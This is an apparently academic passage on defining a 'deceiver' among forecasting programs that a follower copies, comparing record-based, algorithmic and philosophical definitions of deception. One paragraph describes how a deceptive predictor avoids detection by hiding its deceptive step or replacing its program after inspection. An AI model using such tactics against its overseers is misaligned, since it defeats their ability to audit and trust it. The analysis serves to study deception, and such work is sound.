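A follower that weights every predictor doesn't need to label any of them, but others may need to. A newspaper with room for one forecaster has to choose whom to print. A company that wants to buy a forecasting program may need to know how it will behave in another country, and a regulator may have to decide whether a forecaster cheated the public. The newspaper can use the extensional definition, but the company and the regulator need information that the record doesn't contain.

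### What the label is for

To get accurate forecasts, the newspaper needs only the forecasts, the scores and a record of whose forecast it printed each day. A wrong label matters to the newspaper only if acting on it loses points. Dropping an honest forecaster loses none if an equally good one is available. But the newspaper can lose points by acting on the algorithmic label even when the label is correct. The incompetent deceiver reverses its opinions when copied and is then right 60% of the time. If the newspaper drops this forecaster for being a deceiver and has to toss a coin instead, it loses about 10 points in every 100 rounds.

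A deceiver can avoid the extensional label by keeping its gap below the threshold, but that also limits the harm it can do. It can do more harm by saving its errors for high-stakes days or by returning under a new name. It can avoid the algorithmic label by hiding the step that works out who the favourite is, or by replacing the program after the inspection. It can then keep erring every time the newspaper prints its forecast.

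The company needs a label that still applies to new events and new followers, and the extensional label often doesn't. The constant predictors A and B and the deceiving pair have the same record after 100 alternating events, and all four predictors have a gap of 0.50. If every later event is 1 and the follower still uses imitate-the-best, it copies the constant A from round 101 onwards and scores 100 points in the next 100 rounds, while A's gap shrinks to 0.08. With the deceiving pair, the follower scores 0 points in those rounds.

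A company can infer little about what a program will do from the word "deceiver" alone. Under the algorithmic definition, a program that errs whenever it is copied and one that errs only after 50 days of rain are both deceivers. In a dry month, the first is always wrong when copied, while the second may always be right. A company with access to the programs should therefore run them on the conditions it expects. Without access, it can randomise which predictor it follows in similar conditions. A predictor that reacts only to something the company didn't think of will pass either test.

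For the regulator, the worst mistake is to accuse an honest forecaster. Suppose 20 of 1,000 forecasters are deceivers, and a test based on the record flags 90% of the deceivers and 5% of the honest forecasters as deceivers. It flags 18 deceivers and 49 honest forecasters, so 73% of those it flags are honest. The newspaper might not mind, since it can still choose among 931 honest forecasters, but the regulator would make 49 false accusations.

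The regulator also has to find out what a forecaster believed and wanted, which may not be clear even from the forecaster's program. The evidence may have to come from private notes or from trades that profited from the followers' mistakes. A forecaster can claim bad luck, and the regulator can't refute this from the record alone because an honest forecaster could have produced the same record.

| Purpose | What the user must observe | Worst mistake | Does the label need to carry over? | Easiest evasion | More suitable definition |
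|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecasts | Forecasts, scores, whom the follower copied | Dropping the best available predictor or keeping a worse one | Only to the next rounds | New name, errors saved for high stakes | Extensional |
| Predicting behaviour | The rule, or random tests in similar conditions | Missing a reaction that new conditions will trigger | Yes, to new followers and events | Untested trigger, replaced program | Algorithmic, with the rule itself |
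| Assigning blame | Beliefs and aims | Accusing an honest predictor | Yes, to the same person's other forecasts | Pleading bad luck | Algorithmic, if it covers aims |

### The case for each definition

The main argument for the extensional definition is that every follower can apply it and that it is based on what causes the harm. A soothsayer, a bank with a secret model and a neural network all leave a record, and the follower loses points because of their forecasts, whatever produced them.

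Feldbacher-Escamilla provides a precedent for defining such a word by behaviour. He describes learning as an improvement in performance, without requiring any increase in understanding. A learner that is shown ravens may at first answer "black" only half the time. When the share of correct answers rises to 70%, it has learned a little of the rule that all ravens are black, and at 100% it has learned the whole rule. Rats learn in this sense when they try a small amount of unfamiliar food and avoid it after falling ill. He adds that whether it makes sense to say an object learns depends on our purposes.

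But learning in this sense is a disposition, which includes how the learner would respond to ravens it hasn't seen yet. A student who guesses ten answers correctly has a perfect record but may have learned nothing. Similarly, the constant A errs when copied while the events alternate, but it has no disposition to do so. The precedent therefore supports defining a deceiver by its function, which covers more than its record but not the steps of its program.

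The claim that the record tracks the harm also needs correcting, because a predictor with a large gap may still be the best one to copy. To measure harm, the follower has to compare the predictor's success when followed with that of the best alternative. Someone who favours the extensional definition can accept this, since once the follower has copied the alternative often enough, its success is on record too.

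The argument for the algorithmic definition is that "deceiver" seems to describe how a predictor works, much as "poisonous" describes a mushroom that nobody has eaten. Under the record-based definition, the constant B stopped being a deceiver on alternating events when the follower changed its tie-breaking order, although B itself stayed the same. It would be odd if a follower could make a predictor honest by breaking ties differently.

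The algorithmic definition can be correct even if most followers could never tell whether a predictor satisfies it. Feldbacher-Escamilla mentions a similar view about knowledge, called externalism. Suppose somebody looks at a real barn in a district that, unknown to her, is full of painted barn fronts. According to externalists, she doesn't know that it is a barn, because her way of recognising barns is unreliable there, even if she can't discover this. In the same way, we can define a deceiver by its algorithm and still use records and experiments as evidence of whether a particular predictor is one.

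A more serious difficulty is that "how a predictor works" can refer to its function, its procedure or its aim, and these can lead to different verdicts, as they do for the incompetent deceiver and the tipster. The follower may also learn little about its prospects from a definition meant to ignore luck, because nothing may ever trigger the deceptive part of the predictor's rule.

### Intention to cause a false belief

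Philosophers have had a similar dispute about deception in general. The dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", requires no intention. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon objects that it is too broad. By that definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives people. Steffi also deceives Paul when she tells him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he thinks of C. S. Lewis. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

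By this standard, the constant predictors do not deceive anyone, because they have no intentions. A person who enters "always 1" to mislead the follower does deceive it. The deceiving A and B also count as deceivers if they have beliefs and intentions.

Chisholm and Feehan took a much wider view in 1977. They listed four effects of deception: the victim gains a false belief, keeps one, loses a true belief or fails to gain one. The deceiver may cause or merely allow any of these, and needn't intend it. On this view, the constant A deceives the follower in every round in which the follower believes its wrong forecast. But so does every honest forecaster whose mistake is believed. One who is right 70% of the time would deceive a trusting follower in about 30 rounds out of 100, even if she were no less accurate when followed. Because the label applies to nearly all predictors, it doesn't help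 a follower choose between them.

The list of effects also matters for graded forecasts. Suppose a predictor knows that it will rain and announces a probability of 1 when nobody is copying it, but 0.5 when the follower is. The follower had no opinion before and still has none. The algorithmic definition counts this predictor as a deceiver because 0.5 has a lower expected score than 1. Chisholm and Feehan's definition does too, because the predictor keeps the follower from gaining a true belief. Mahon, however, argues that keeping people ignorant is different from deceiving them.

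A predictor in a yes/no game can't stay neutral in this way. The predictor that could always be right, but deliberately limited itself to 60% accuracy while keeping the lead, gave the follower a false belief in 40 of every 100 rounds. It is therefore a deceiver under the traditional definition, although its gap is zero.

Deceiving also requires success, which lying does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which guards ask a prisoner where his comrade is hiding. The prisoner thinks his comrade is with his cousins, but tells the guards he is in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. The prisoner lied, but he didn't deceive them about the hiding place. The incompetent deceiver is in the same position in the 60% of followed rounds when its reversed opinion is right.

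A true statement, on the other hand, can deceive. In an old joke from the same entry, a man on his way to Pinsk tells a suspicious acquaintance that he is going to Pinsk. The acquaintance accuses the man of saying so to make him believe the destination is Minsk. If a follower acts on the opposite of a predictor's forecasts, the predictor can deceive it in the same way by announcing its best guess.

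The formal algorithmic definition does not cover this trick, because it covers only forecasts that are worse than the predictor's best guess. A definition based on the follower's expected score instead of the predictor's would also cover an honest predictor that always announces its best guess, since a follower that reverses the forecasts does equally badly with both predictors. In that case, the deceiver differs from the honest predictor only in its intention.

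### Misleading signals that benefit the sender

Biologists and game theorists need a definition of deception that also covers creatures without intentions. They use a simple game that David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an act.

Fallis and Lewis discuss the definition of deception that the philosopher Brian Skyrms gave for such games in 2010. For Skyrms, a signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Misinformation is deception if the sender sends it systematically and benefits from it while harming the receiver.

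Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea but object to the details. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and a player turns over the third cup and finds nothing. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is empty, so the probability of a false state has gone up, and Skyrms's definition counts the observation as misinformation. But the player has only learned that the ball isn't under the third cup. Fallis and Lewis therefore call a signal misleading only if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate.

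This affects Skyrms's argument, against Immanuel Kant, that universal deception is possible, because the argument uses his definition. In *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015), Fallis replies that the signals in Skyrms's games leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been, but don't mislead her. The disagreement resembles the one over the predictor that announces 0.5.

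Skyrms measures the sender's benefit against what it would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth. But the sender could earn 12 with a signal that tells the receiver nothing, so it may be sending the misleading one by mistake. Fallis and Lewis require a benefit that explains why the sender misleads the receiver. They don't require the receiver to lose anything, because people often tell white lies for the hearer's own good. In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez objects instead that definitions like Skyrms's classify some signals as deceptive even though the sender and receiver are cooperating perfectly.

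Definitions based on benefit are hard to apply to prediction games, where the only payoff is the score. A and B give up a point whenever they mislead the follower, so they gain nothing and aren't deceivers under these definitions. To apply the definitions, we have to add a reward from outside the game, such as the profit of a forecaster who sells the shares that his followers are buying. Suppose a predictor earns 1 for each of its own correct forecasts and 2 for each of the follower's wrong ones. When the follower copies it, the deceiving A earns 2 by being wrong and only 1 by being right.

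The constant A also earns 2 each time the follower copies its wrong forecast. If the follower takes that forecast as a sign of what will happen, A meets all of Skyrms's conditions while the events alternate. A doesn't meet Fallis and Lewis's conditions, because the reward doesn't explain its forecast. It would forecast 1 whatever it earned.

The incompetent deceiver earns less by deceiving than it would by reporting its opinions honestly. Over 100 followed rounds, its reversed opinions are right 60 times, which earns it 60 + 2 × 40 = 140. Its honest opinions would be right 40 times and earn it 40 + 2 × 60 = 160. It still misleads the follower in 40 rounds and meets Skyrms's conditions in each of them, but the reward can't explain why it reverses its opinions.

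The table compares the verdicts under the assumptions that the deceivers have beliefs and intentions, that the events for both versions of A alternate, and that the follower believes its favourite.

| Definition | Deceiving A | Constant A | Incompetent deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensional, threshold 0.10 | yes | yes | no |
| Algorithmic, compared with the predictor's own best guess | yes | no | yes |
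| Traditional | yes | no | in 40% of followed rounds |
| Chisholm and Feehan | yes | yes | in 40% of followed rounds |
| Skyrms, with the outside reward | yes | yes | in 40% of followed rounds |
| Fallis and Lewis, with the outside reward | yes | no | no |

Even the deceiving A gets these verdicts only because the follower trusts it. Suppose the follower raises its probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.7 when its favourite forecasts rain. If the favourite always errs when copied, the day will be dry, and the follower's probability for the true outcome will have fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. But a follower that knew the favourite's rule would treat a forecast of rain as a sure sign of a dry day. Fallis and Lewis assume in their examples that the receiver responds optimally to the sender's strategy. Such a receiver could predict the weather perfectly from this deceiver's forecasts until the deceiver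 changed its rule.

The same question arises about fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Once the males have adapted, the signal correctly indicates to them that either a mate or a predator is nearby. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether the signal is still deceptive at that point. Fallis and Lewis concluded in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that it is not deceptive, although they agreed that it seems so. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they avoid this conclusion with a new account of what signals mean, under which the imitation does mislead the males.

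In *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, McWhirter found no earlier definition fully adequate and proposed another that compares a sender with others in its population. As Fallis and Lewis describe his theory, a sender deceives if it benefits from using a signal differently from the average sender.

This definition works well when there is one deceiver among many honest forecasters, and the follower trusts the deceiver because forecasters are usually honest. But A and B are the only predictors in their game and both use the same rule, so neither departs from the average. Fallis and Lewis object more generally that if a whole population adopts a misleading strategy, nobody counts as deceptive under this definition.

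### Using two words

Using separate words for the two properties would remove some of these disagreements. Philosophers who think deception must be intentional, such as Thomas Carson, use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intention. One could similarly call a predictor "harmful to follow" based on its record, and reserve "deceiver" for one whose rule or aim is to mislead.

The deceiving A and B would then be both deceivers and harmful to follow. The constant pair on alternating events and the traffic model whose forecasts cause jams would be harmful to follow without being deceivers. The incompetent deceiver would be a deceiver that is harmless to follow. None of these predictors would be a counterexample to either definition any more, because the two definitions would no longer define the same word.

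Two words would also help when an adversary chooses the events to defeat the follower. The constant predictors A and B would be harmful to follow in such a game, but any deception would be the adversary's. Kant described someone who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. He makes no statement, but he expects the thief to draw the wrong conclusion from the bag. The adversary similarly arranges the predictors' records to mislead the follower.

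The practical advantage is greatest when somebody publishes the labels. The 49 honest forecasters in the regulator's example would have a warning attached to their forecasts without being accused of anything. A follower could act on the warning at once, while the regulator looked for evidence of intention.

Both terms would still need a precise definition. "Harmful to follow" should depend on a comparison with the best alternative. Judged by the gap alone, a specialist whom a family doctor consults mainly about hard cases could also count as harmful to follow, even if nobody else does better on those cases. "Deceiver" could still mean either a predictor whose rule reacts to being copied or one that aims to mislead. The first meaning is more useful to the company that wants to buy a program, and the second to the regulator.
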